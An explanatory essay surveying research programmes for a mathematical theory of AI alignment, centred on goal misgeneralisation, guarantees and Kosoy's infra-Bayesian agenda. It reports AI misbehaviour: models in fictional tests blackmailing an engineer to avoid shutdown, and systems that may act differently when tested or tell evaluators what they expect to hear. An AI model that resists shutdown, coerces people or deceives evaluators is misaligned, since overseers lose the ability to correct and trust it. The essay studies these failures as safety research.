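# Four research programmes for a mathematical theory of AI alignment, and how far each has advanced

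## What a mathematical theory of alignment would have to prove

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Developers currently judge alignment by testing a trained system in as many situations as they can think of, and they correct the faults they find before releasing it. A mathematical theory of alignment would let them derive the system's behaviour in untested situations from facts about the system or its training. No such theory exists for the neural networks behind current AI systems. Four research programmes are working on parts of one, and all of them respond to a gap in the way networks learn.

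### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next in a text. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly finds the small change to the parameters that would lower the loss fastest and makes that change. Each step replaces the parameters θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η sets the size of the step. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a surface over all possible parameter values, called the loss landscape, and training as a walk downhill on it.

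A language model first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining). Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Training changes the model through millions of automatic updates. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers control little in this process beyond the data, architecture, optimiser and step size.

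Perfect performance on the training data is logically compatible with almost any behaviour on other inputs. Suppose a function f matches the data at the points x₁, …, xₙ. Then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ), for any number c, because the added term is zero at every data point. At any other point, the two functions can differ by as much as one likes, depending on c. Neural networks have the same problem, since infinitely many functions fit any finite training set. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from the architecture, the optimiser, and the order and form of the data.

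### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

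In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It had learned to move right. The reward contained no mistake, but moving right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training, so no amount of success there could show which of the two the agent had learned.

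Success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun with 100,000 training levels in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two components of the training algorithm, one that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, moving away from the positions the critic rated best. The two components had learned different proxies for the same reward.

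The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But this fix requires knowing which goals the training data fail to distinguish. Those goals are obvious in a game with one coin, but nobody has a list of them for a general-purpose assistant.

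*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the lesson as a theorem. The theorem concerns an intended goal U, a rival goal Ũ, and the set S of conditions under which training happens. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if, under every condition in S, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. If training is ambiguous, the goals diverge substantially, and the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S, then it may output one that pursues Ũ outside S, because an agent pursuing Ũ is also optimal for U throughout S. The same reasoning applies to honesty. Even if human evaluators never make a mistake during training, the result may be a system that predicts what the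 evaluators would believe instead of reporting its own best guess.

The theorem covers training procedures that favour no agent over another among those with a perfect training record, whereas gradient descent has inductive biases that favour some of them. It therefore shows only that an agent with a good training record may misgeneralise, not that it will or how often. Any guarantee against misgeneralisation must also rely on a fact about the biases, training conditions that separate the goals, a different training objective, or a check on the finished system.

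### A case from a developer

In a recent example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the problem to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations. That training had been enough for chat, but it did not carry over to the failing scenarios, where the model worked on its own and operated software tools.

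To close the gap, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers so that they also discussed the values at stake brought it down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant merely gives advice, worked equally well and also improved the results of a broader alignment assessment. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in the test. Anthropic says its auditing methods still cannot rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

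Whether this is strictly goal misgeneralisation is debatable. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories; it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model failed to carry its trained character into a new setting rather than learning a wrong goal. The diagnosis is the company's own, and the scenarios were invented. Still, the model's good behaviour in chat did not establish how it would behave with tools, and the developers learned this from tests afterwards.

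Behaviour can also spread where nobody wants it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to reward metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without it. The habit was a harmless verbal tic rather than a goal, but it surprised OpenAI by spreading, whereas the other company was surprised that its training did not spread. Both companies worked out the reason only afterwards. UK AISI complains that most explanations of such failures are produced after the event, when a theory should have predicted them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether behaviour can be predicted from the training pipeline, using agents trained with over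 100 different pipelines and each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a proved statement about a system's behaviour that holds whenever its assumptions hold. To judge one, a reader needs to know its assumptions, its conclusion, and the object it describes. The object is easy to overlook, but it matters because a correct proof can be about something that nobody builds.

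Testing alone does not produce guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One can infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the inference no longer holds. A capable AI system is harder to test, because it might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

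The most abstract guarantees concern an idealised learner, which is an agent defined by a mathematical rule and often given unlimited computing power. Theorems about such agents usually bound their regret, which is the total reward a learner loses over time compared with a benchmark policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, a learner loses about 1,000 units over a million steps, or 0.1% of what was available. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero over time. However, the bound covers only the total, so it allows a thousand bad decisions at unspecified moments, and some of those moments could be dangerous.

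Many of these theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A forecaster who considers only coins with a fixed bias, and sees heads and tails strictly alternate, will settle on "50% heads" and never notice the pattern. Realizability is hard to defend for an agent in the real world, because the world is larger than the agent and contains it.

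A second kind of proof would show that a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as quantities such as data, computation and training time grow. Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus to work on such questions, calls this an asymptotic guarantee. According to its founders, such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, or for any other learner powerful enough to be a plausible route to general intelligence. They do not plan to prove one for neural networks, but hope to prove that certain protocols are safe if training behaves in certain ways, and then to bring practice as close to those conditions as they can.

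*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how much can depend on such a condition. Ordinary training maximises average reward, which a rare level with the coin in an odd place hardly affects. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret in any environment, where regret is the shortfall from the best that any policy could do there. Rare levels then count as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, and impossible when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust, but they did not always find a policy of the kind the theorem requires, and the theorem guarantees nothing in those cases.

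A theory could also leave training aside and prove a safety property of one deployed system within a mathematical model of its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs of this type. The strongest would show that the system meets a formal safety requirement on every input, and a weaker one would put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Such a proof concerns a real system, but it depends on the model including every effect of the system that bears on safety.

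Finally, measured regularities with a theory behind them can justify a good deal of confidence, though they are not guarantees. Bridges are the usual comparison. By Dalrymple and colleagues' figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by learning which quantities to measure and how far they could extrapolate from them, not by proving that each bridge would stand. A comparable theory of deep learning would let developers forecast behaviour from measurements taken during training and know roughly when the forecasts would fail.

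### The four programmes

The learning-theoretic agenda, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, studies the agent. It aims to prove what an ideal agent can achieve, and how such an agent could come to serve a person's goals, without assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment (realizability). Its main tool, infra-Bayesianism, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them and judges each action by the worst case in the set.

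Singular learning theory studies the training process. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain how the geometry of the loss landscape influences which solutions a model tends to learn, and Timaeus applies it to alignment. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that because developers align models mostly by choosing training data, alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes generalisation. The paper also considers two objections, that this understanding may be unnecessary and that it may be out of reach.

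The natural abstractions programme, which grew from the ideas of the independent researcher John Wentworth, is about the concepts a system learns. Researchers hope to prove that different learners in the same world must arrive at concepts that translate into one another. People could then find their own concepts inside a network and state goals in terms of them.

Guaranteed safe AI concerns the system together with its surroundings. Its supporters would build a world model and a safety specification, and would accept a system only if it came with a proof certificate showing that it meets the specification within the model.

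### A scale for progress

Programmes with such different objects are hard to compare by counting theorems. A scale of five steps makes the comparison easier.

1. Definitions: researchers have fixed the central terms precisely enough to prove or refute claims about them.
2. Theorems: they have proved claims that bear on alignment.
3. Assumptions: someone has shown that the theorems' assumptions hold, at least approximately, for systems that people actually build.
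4. Predictions: the theory has made predictions about large networks, and experiments have confirmed them.
5. Use: a developer or a government has relied on the results in a decision about a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

Each step can be harder than it looks. Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation formally, by asking whether an agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following some fixed rule. They could calculate the answer in a small grid world, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues gets only as far as the second step, because real training procedures are not indifferent in the way it assumes. A programme also doesn't have to complete the steps in order. Researchers can confirm a theory's predictions in large networks before anyone has shown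 that its assumptions hold there.

The founders of Resolution are bluntest about the last step. They write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They have a reason to say so, since they are raising money for a larger organisation, but several of them come from Timaeus, so they are also criticising their own work.

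## The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

### Why Kosoy wants a theory of agents

The learning-theoretic agenda starts with agents in general rather than the frontier models that companies train. Kosoy uses "agent" to mean any system that has goals, learns a detailed model of the world around it, and uses the model to make long-term plans, so people count as well as machines. In an interview with Will Petillo (2023), she complained that disputes about whether an AI design is safe rely on hand-waving philosophy because nobody has a precise definition of an aligned agent.

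Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that such a definition would let researchers build a mathematical model of an AI system and its user, and prove that within the model the system serves the user's goals. If they couldn't find a proof, they could at least state an exact conjecture and collect evidence for it, as cryptographers do. The assumptions could still fail, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. But Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a series of heuristic steps, any of which could be wrong or hide an assumption.

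Kosoy also thinks the theory has to cover agency as a whole. If researchers fail to understand some aspect of agency, she expects an AI system without it to be too weak to protect people from dangerous AIs. She expects a system that has it to be misaligned, because only a narrow range of systems are aligned and an aspect researchers don't understand will probably put the system outside that range. This last step will not persuade anyone who thinks ordinary training makes systems roughly aligned, but the argument does explain why her collaborators work on questions that seem remote from safety.

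The agenda starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives shorter programs more weight (the Solomonoff prior), adjusts the weights as observations come in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Kosoy also objects that AIXI does well on average over its hypotheses, which guarantees little about the one world it is in. She adds that it can value only its own observations, judges the simplicity of a hypothesis from its own point of view, and provides no test for which real systems are agents. Infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses one obstacle to a guarantee for the actual world, namely that this world is not among the agent's hypotheses.

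### An agent cannot hold a full model of its world

An agent has to compute with a hypothesis to use it, so each of its hypotheses must take less computation than the agent itself carries out. An exact description of the world takes more, because the world contains the agent and usually other agents too, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world exactly. Self-reference also rules out an exact description, because an agent with an exact prediction of its own next action could read it and do the opposite.

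In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) calls this limit irreflexivity and applies it to several cases that matter for alignment. A system that rewrites its own code needs a model of itself, but that model cannot be perfect. Two agents also cannot both have perfect models of each other, since Alice's model of Bob would have to contain Bob's model of Alice, and so on without end.

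A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate the thing it is learning about. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which function it has with one query. If it submits n points with every pair joined, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Another commenter granted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it only gives strong reason to expect non-realizability for practical agents and doesn't prove it for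 all learners.

A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions will converge to the truth about whatever happens under the policy it follows, but only when realizability holds. Without it, the errors are sometimes small, as with the forecaster who sees an alternating coin and settles on 50%. Gelb also gives a worse case. The forecaster again considers only coins of fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, so after h heads in n flips it puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips the forecaster has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at 6/9, or two-thirds, but eight tails follow. After 31 flips the estimate is two-thirds again. The next 32 flips are tails, and the forecaster still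 favours heads for the first 11 of them. The errors never stop, because the forecaster favours the wrong side for about a third of every run and the runs keep getting longer.

The problem is even worse when the environment can predict the learner. In another of Gelb's examples, a predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of them. Bob can bet on an answer or decline, and he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his answers do not influence the truth, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, or 5 cents, and accepts the bet. But Omega can foresee his answers to both questions. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega asks one that he gets wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75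 × 1 = −0.475).

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy says that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All their hypotheses are simple enough to compute with, so they assign probability 1 to the world being that simple, which is false.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. A hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains its own limits, so a worst member exists. For a single event, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45", and the agent makes no claim about where in the interval the truth lies. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning ignorance that no single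 probability expresses.

The agent chooses a policy by the maximin rule. It values each policy at its lowest expected reward under any distribution μ in a credal set C, written min_{μ∈C} E_μ[reward], and chooses the policy with the highest value.

Suppose an agent must choose between two arms of a slot machine. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5. Arm B pays 1 with a probability that can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and can change before every pull. A maximin agent compares the worst-case expected payoffs, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and picks A. A Bayesian agent must first put a distribution on the interval. If the distribution is uniform, it values B at 0.6 and picks B, but if the distribution is concentrated near 0.4, it picks A. The Bayesian agent's choice therefore depends on an assumption that the problem does not supply, whereas the maximin agent is guaranteed an expected payoff of 0.5 per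 pull.

Maximin differs from minimising the largest regret, the rule that earlier work used against goal misgeneralisation. If B's probability was 0.9, pulling A would fall short of the best choice by 0.4. Pulling B could fall short by at most 0.2, so an agent that minimised its largest regret would pick B.

Like a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent normally holds many hypotheses and gives each a prior weight. To value a policy, it finds the worst-case expected reward within each hypothesis and averages these by weight. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value is Σ wᵢ · min E_μ[reward] over μ in Cᵢ. Gelb's other character, Ingrid, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose its question. For any pair of answers she could give, betting has a negative expected reward under some member of the set. Declining is worth exactly zero, so she declines.

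Partial models are useful when only part of the world is predictable. Suppose a source prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s in which every even-numbered bit is 0, and the agent has no idea what governs the others. Before each bit, it may bet 1 unit at even odds or sit out. The matching credal set contains every distribution that makes the even-numbered bits 0 with certainty, whatever it does with the odd-numbered ones. By betting on 0 at the even positions and sitting out the rest, the agent is guaranteed 500 units over 1,000 bits. Betting at the odd positions cannot improve its worst case.

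By contrast, consider a Bayesian who considers only coins of fixed bias and doesn't bet when 0 and 1 look equally likely. If the odd-numbered bits all happen to be 1, this Bayesian sees one more 1 than 0 before every even-numbered bit, bets on 1, and loses each time, ending 500 units down. Adding the hypothesis "0 at even positions, a fair coin at odd ones" would let it match the infra-Bayesian on the even bits. But it would still be certain that the odd bits are fair coin flips, and if better odds led it to bet on them, a source that could predict its bets could exploit it the way Omega exploits Bob.

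Bayesian methods can still work in some of these cases. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of prediction with the Solomonoff prior learns a computable pattern in part of a sequence, even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. The result concerns deterministic patterns and an idealised predictor, and extending it to agents that act is an open problem.

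### Updating without abandoning the plan

Plain credal sets cause problems when an agent has to act after observing something. A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why. The urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is black or yellow, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player gets $1 at once. Otherwise the player learns only that it is not yellow, guesses red or black, and gets $1 if the guess is right.

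Before the draw, a plan to name black is worth 2/3 whatever the mix, because it pays on every ball that isn't red. A plan to name red pays on red and yellow, so it is worth only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. A player following maximin therefore plans to name black. The player then hears that the ball is not yellow, and updates each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. If both unknown balls were yellow, the ball must be red, so naming black now has a worst case of 0, while naming red has a worst case of 1/3. The player switches to red, even though the original plan already accounted for this news.

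Kosoy and Appel repaired this by enlarging the mathematical object. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built a first small working agent of this kind, an affine measure is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a reward function f the value

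λ·E_μ[f] + b.

Kosoy and Appel replace the credal set with a set of such pairs, which they call an infradistribution. Its value is again the lowest value given by any of its members. An ordinary distribution is the case where λ = 1 and b = 0.

Let L be 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let g be the reward the agent's plan earns over a whole history. The update turns (λμ, b) into

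(λμL, b + λ·E_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The first entry keeps only the histories consistent with the observation, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, so it preserves the probability each distribution gave the observation. The second entry, the offset, increases by whatever the plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out. A final rescaling gives a constant reward of 0 the value 0 and a constant reward of 1 the value 1, without changing how policies rank.

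In the urn, let p be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. After the news, each affine measure keeps 1/3 for red and p for black, and has an offset of 2/3 − p for the dollar that yellow would have paid. Naming red is now worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which is 1/3 in the worst case. Naming black is worth p + (2/3 − p), which is always 2/3, so the player sticks to black. Yellow was likely in the mixes where black is unlikely, so the offset compensates for the low chance of black, whereas simple conditioning discards it.

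When the set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy notes that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms. The rule keeps the agent consistent, but it makes the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what the agent stood to gain if the observation had come out differently, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its goals.

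### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a player can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one holding $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if Omega, a predictor that is always right, predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. But players who take both leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box leave with $1 million. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, recommends taking only the closed box, but Kosoy points to other puzzles in which it fails.

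Kosoy treats the puzzle as a case of non-realizability, because Omega simulates the player and so the player cannot simulate Omega. The infra-Bayesian player's hypothesis therefore leaves Omega's prediction open, as Knightian uncertainty, and adds only that a false prediction never occurs. Formally, the set of distributions that follow a false prediction is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a false prediction can never be the worst case. The worst case is then a correct prediction, which gives the player $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so a maximin player takes one box. Kosoy argues that a learner could arrive at this hypothesis by playing repeatedly, since it would never see a prediction fail.

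The predictor need not be perfect. Aryal and colleagues use a closed box worth $10 or nothing and an open one worth $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched from two boxes to one at that point. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested the decision rule and not learning.

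The offset also matters in counterfactual mugging, a related puzzle. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays $1 million, but only if it predicted that the player would have paid on heads. Before the flip, agreeing to pay is worth $499,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss. For an infra-Bayesian player who sees heads, the prediction "will pay" comes with an offset of $500,000, half of the million on the tails branch, and "will refuse" comes with an offset of zero. Since a false prediction is impossible, paying is worth $500,000 less half of the $100, and refusing is worth zero, so the player pays.

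Kosoy told Filan that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type, but she also described a limit. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega fills the big box if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly expects the player to take both and leaves the big box empty, the player never sees it full, so nothing tests the prediction and the hypothesis cannot rule out the error. The method works only under pseudocausality, Kosoy and Appel's term for the condition that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy suggests treating this condition as a standard for which problems are fair, since one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular type of agent. That defence is weaker here than in the general case, because people can easily understand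 the transparent version and see which policy would pay better.

### Is worst-case choice too timid?

Almost any action could end badly if the set of distributions is wide enough. An agent whose only hypothesis about arm B was that its chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.9 would always pull A, even if B actually gave a reward nine times in ten.

The reply is that a wide interval should be only one hypothesis among many. One world can satisfy many partial models. If B always pays with probability 0.9, then "B always pays with probability at least 0.3" and "B always pays with probability at least 0.85" are both true. The second supports a guarantee of 0.85 per pull. Regret against a hypothesis is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis to be true. An agent with low regret against every true hypothesis must therefore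 come close to 0.85 per pull in the long run, which it cannot do by pulling A. Kosoy told Filan that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, "you will learn this fact and exploit it".

The prior weights already push in this direction. Suppose the agent considers only these two hypotheses, with the wide one capped at 0.9. Even for a single pull, B is the better choice if "at least 0.85" has a weight above about 36%. Over many pulls, a lower weight is enough, because each test of B risks 0.2 but could reveal an extra 0.35 on every later pull. If nature instead lowers B's probability whenever the agent relies on B, the favourable hypothesis is false, and caution about B protects the agent.

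However, the reply holds only if the favourable hypothesis is in the prior and the agent can experiment without making an irreversible mistake, which Kosoy calls a trap. Suppose that under one hypothesis action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that under another hypothesis the reverse is true. No agent can keep its regret low under both. The regret bounds that Kosoy and Appel have proved cover more limited settings, and they don't show that worst-case choice (maximin) is the right rule. Kosoy has conjectured that a set of natural axioms singles out maximin, and writes that a proof would do much to settle such doubts.

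### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agents described so far model the world as a stream of their own actions and observations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates how this can go wrong with the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in the agent's camera turns the same colour. The hypothesis would be enormously long in terms of particles and fields, but it is short in terms of camera input, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give it far too much credence. Kosoy worries more about hypotheses on which the agent's experience is a simulation run by someone who wants to influence what the agent does. Defining goals in terms of observations is also a problem. An agent should be able to care about people it isn't observing, and two agents whose goals concern different streams of observations have no common terms in which their goals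 could agree.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, answer with hypotheses about physics and computations together. A function called the bridge transform determines from such a hypothesis which computations the universe runs. The idea can be illustrated with lists that each answer every calculation of interest, with some answers right and some wrong. A given history of the physical universe is compatible with some of these lists. If all the compatible lists have 7 × 9 = 63, then something in that history settled the answer, perhaps a calculator or 63 objects in a grid, and the computation took place. If the compatible lists give different answers for 7 × 9, nothing in the history depended on the answer, and the computation did not take place.

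The agent's reward then depends on which computations run. All such agents' goals can therefore be expressed in the same terms, which gives "these two agents want the same thing" an exact meaning. This approach also commits the theory to the disputed metaphysical view that a person exists if the computation that makes up their mind runs somewhere.

### Physicalist superimitation

Physicalist superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for using all this to align an AI. She earlier called it PreDCA, and has since renamed it computational superimitation. A superimitator takes in another agent's policy and pursues the same goals, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would go through these steps:

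1. Find all the agents among the computations that the universe runs.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or several.
3. Infer the user's utility function, a numerical measure of how much the user values each outcome.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's user. These steps define the goal but do not provide an algorithm for reaching it.

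Finding agents requires a measure of how agent-like a system is. Any behaviour, even a rock's, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving exactly that way. Kosoy therefore scores a system by how well a goal and a set of beliefs explain its behaviour, minus a penalty for how contrived they are. She would identify the user by cause and effect. The AI might start up in a room where the user can see all its output and it can watch the user through a camera, which creates a tighter causal loop than it has with anyone else. The room must contain no other agent. The AI would imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

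Kosoy hopes for a theorem showing that the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI may know far more than the user, as long as it reached its conclusions from a starting point the user shares. She includes beliefs because an AI with the right goals could still accept a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, such as one that contains a hostile agent. Kosoy thinks hers is the only protocol with an account of how to prevent this robustly.

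That account rests on the conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, should reach similar conclusions. Agents of the older type can reach different conclusions because, if Alice is much more influential than Bob, she has more reason to suspect that someone is simulating her. But a simulation of Alice that includes her view of Bob must also run Bob, and a physicalist Bob would take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as she does. Kosoy considers the objection that a crude copy of Bob might be enough to fool Alice, and thinks the matter is unclear.

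Most of the proof is missing. In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as informal and put the general theory of agents ahead of it in her plan. It isn't known whether a person's utility function can be recovered from their behaviour. She conjectured that the function is essentially unique for a perfect AIXI-like agent, but later noted that the conjecture as she had stated it was false. Even a correct version would leave a difficulty, because inference is exact only for a perfect agent, which an AI could not improve on. She hopes that greater computing power would give the AI its advantage over the user. It is also an open question whether the theory should treat people as physicalist agents. To critics who say that people have no utility function, she replies that calling an AI "aligned" already presupposes reasonably definite human values. That may be true, but the proof would also require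 that a formal procedure can extract those values.

The objection Kosoy took most seriously concerned a constraint called monotonicity. The original bridge transform could never rule out that a given computation was running. A worst-case planner then has no reason to prevent a bad computation, since its worst case includes that computation whatever the planner does. An AI built this way would ignore a user's wish to prevent certain computations, such as one that amounts to a person in pain.

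*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a solution, a "conservative" bridge transform that first discards every possibility in which more computations run than the physical facts require, and then restores the minimum needed for consistency. The essay proves that this transform can yield any consistent hypothesis about computations, including that particular programs are not running. This removes the constraint but loses an attractive property of the old transform, because making the agent's beliefs about physics more specific can now add possibilities that the vaguer beliefs had excluded. An agent that starts out knowing nothing even ends up certain that physics and computation are unconnected. Nobody has yet found axioms that would single out one bridge transform as correct. According to the essay, the largest gap is that no one has defined regret for physicalist agents in a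 way that lets them learn, so there are no regret bounds on which to base a proof of alignment.

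## What the learning-theoretic agenda has proved and built

Nobody has proved a regret bound for physicalist agents, but several exist for simpler infra-Bayesian learners. They address the basic question of whether an agent that starts with many partial models can find the useful ones quickly enough to benefit from them.

### Bandits with changeable arms

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome. Its choice doesn't affect which options it has later. In the simplest classical theory, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) instead gives each arm a credal set of distributions. On each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and which one may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the arm just chosen.

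One of the thesis's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. How residents divide their trips between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, so the hypotheses don't specify it. The learner looks for timings that keep waiting times low under the worst possible division. Classical theory with fixed distributions doesn't apply, because drivers' habits change. Theories that allow for change usually require the reward to depend on the timings in some regular way, but drivers might switch roads abruptly once a red light exceeds a certain length.

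Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and pulls the arm that carries this guarantee. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about the outcomes within each hypothesis. If the chosen hypothesis is true, the learner earns at least the guaranteed amount on average. If rewards keep falling short, the average outcome will contradict the hypothesis, and the algorithm will discard it along with any others that the data rule out.

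After N rounds, the learner's regret against the true hypothesis is at most of order

(R/σ) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N,

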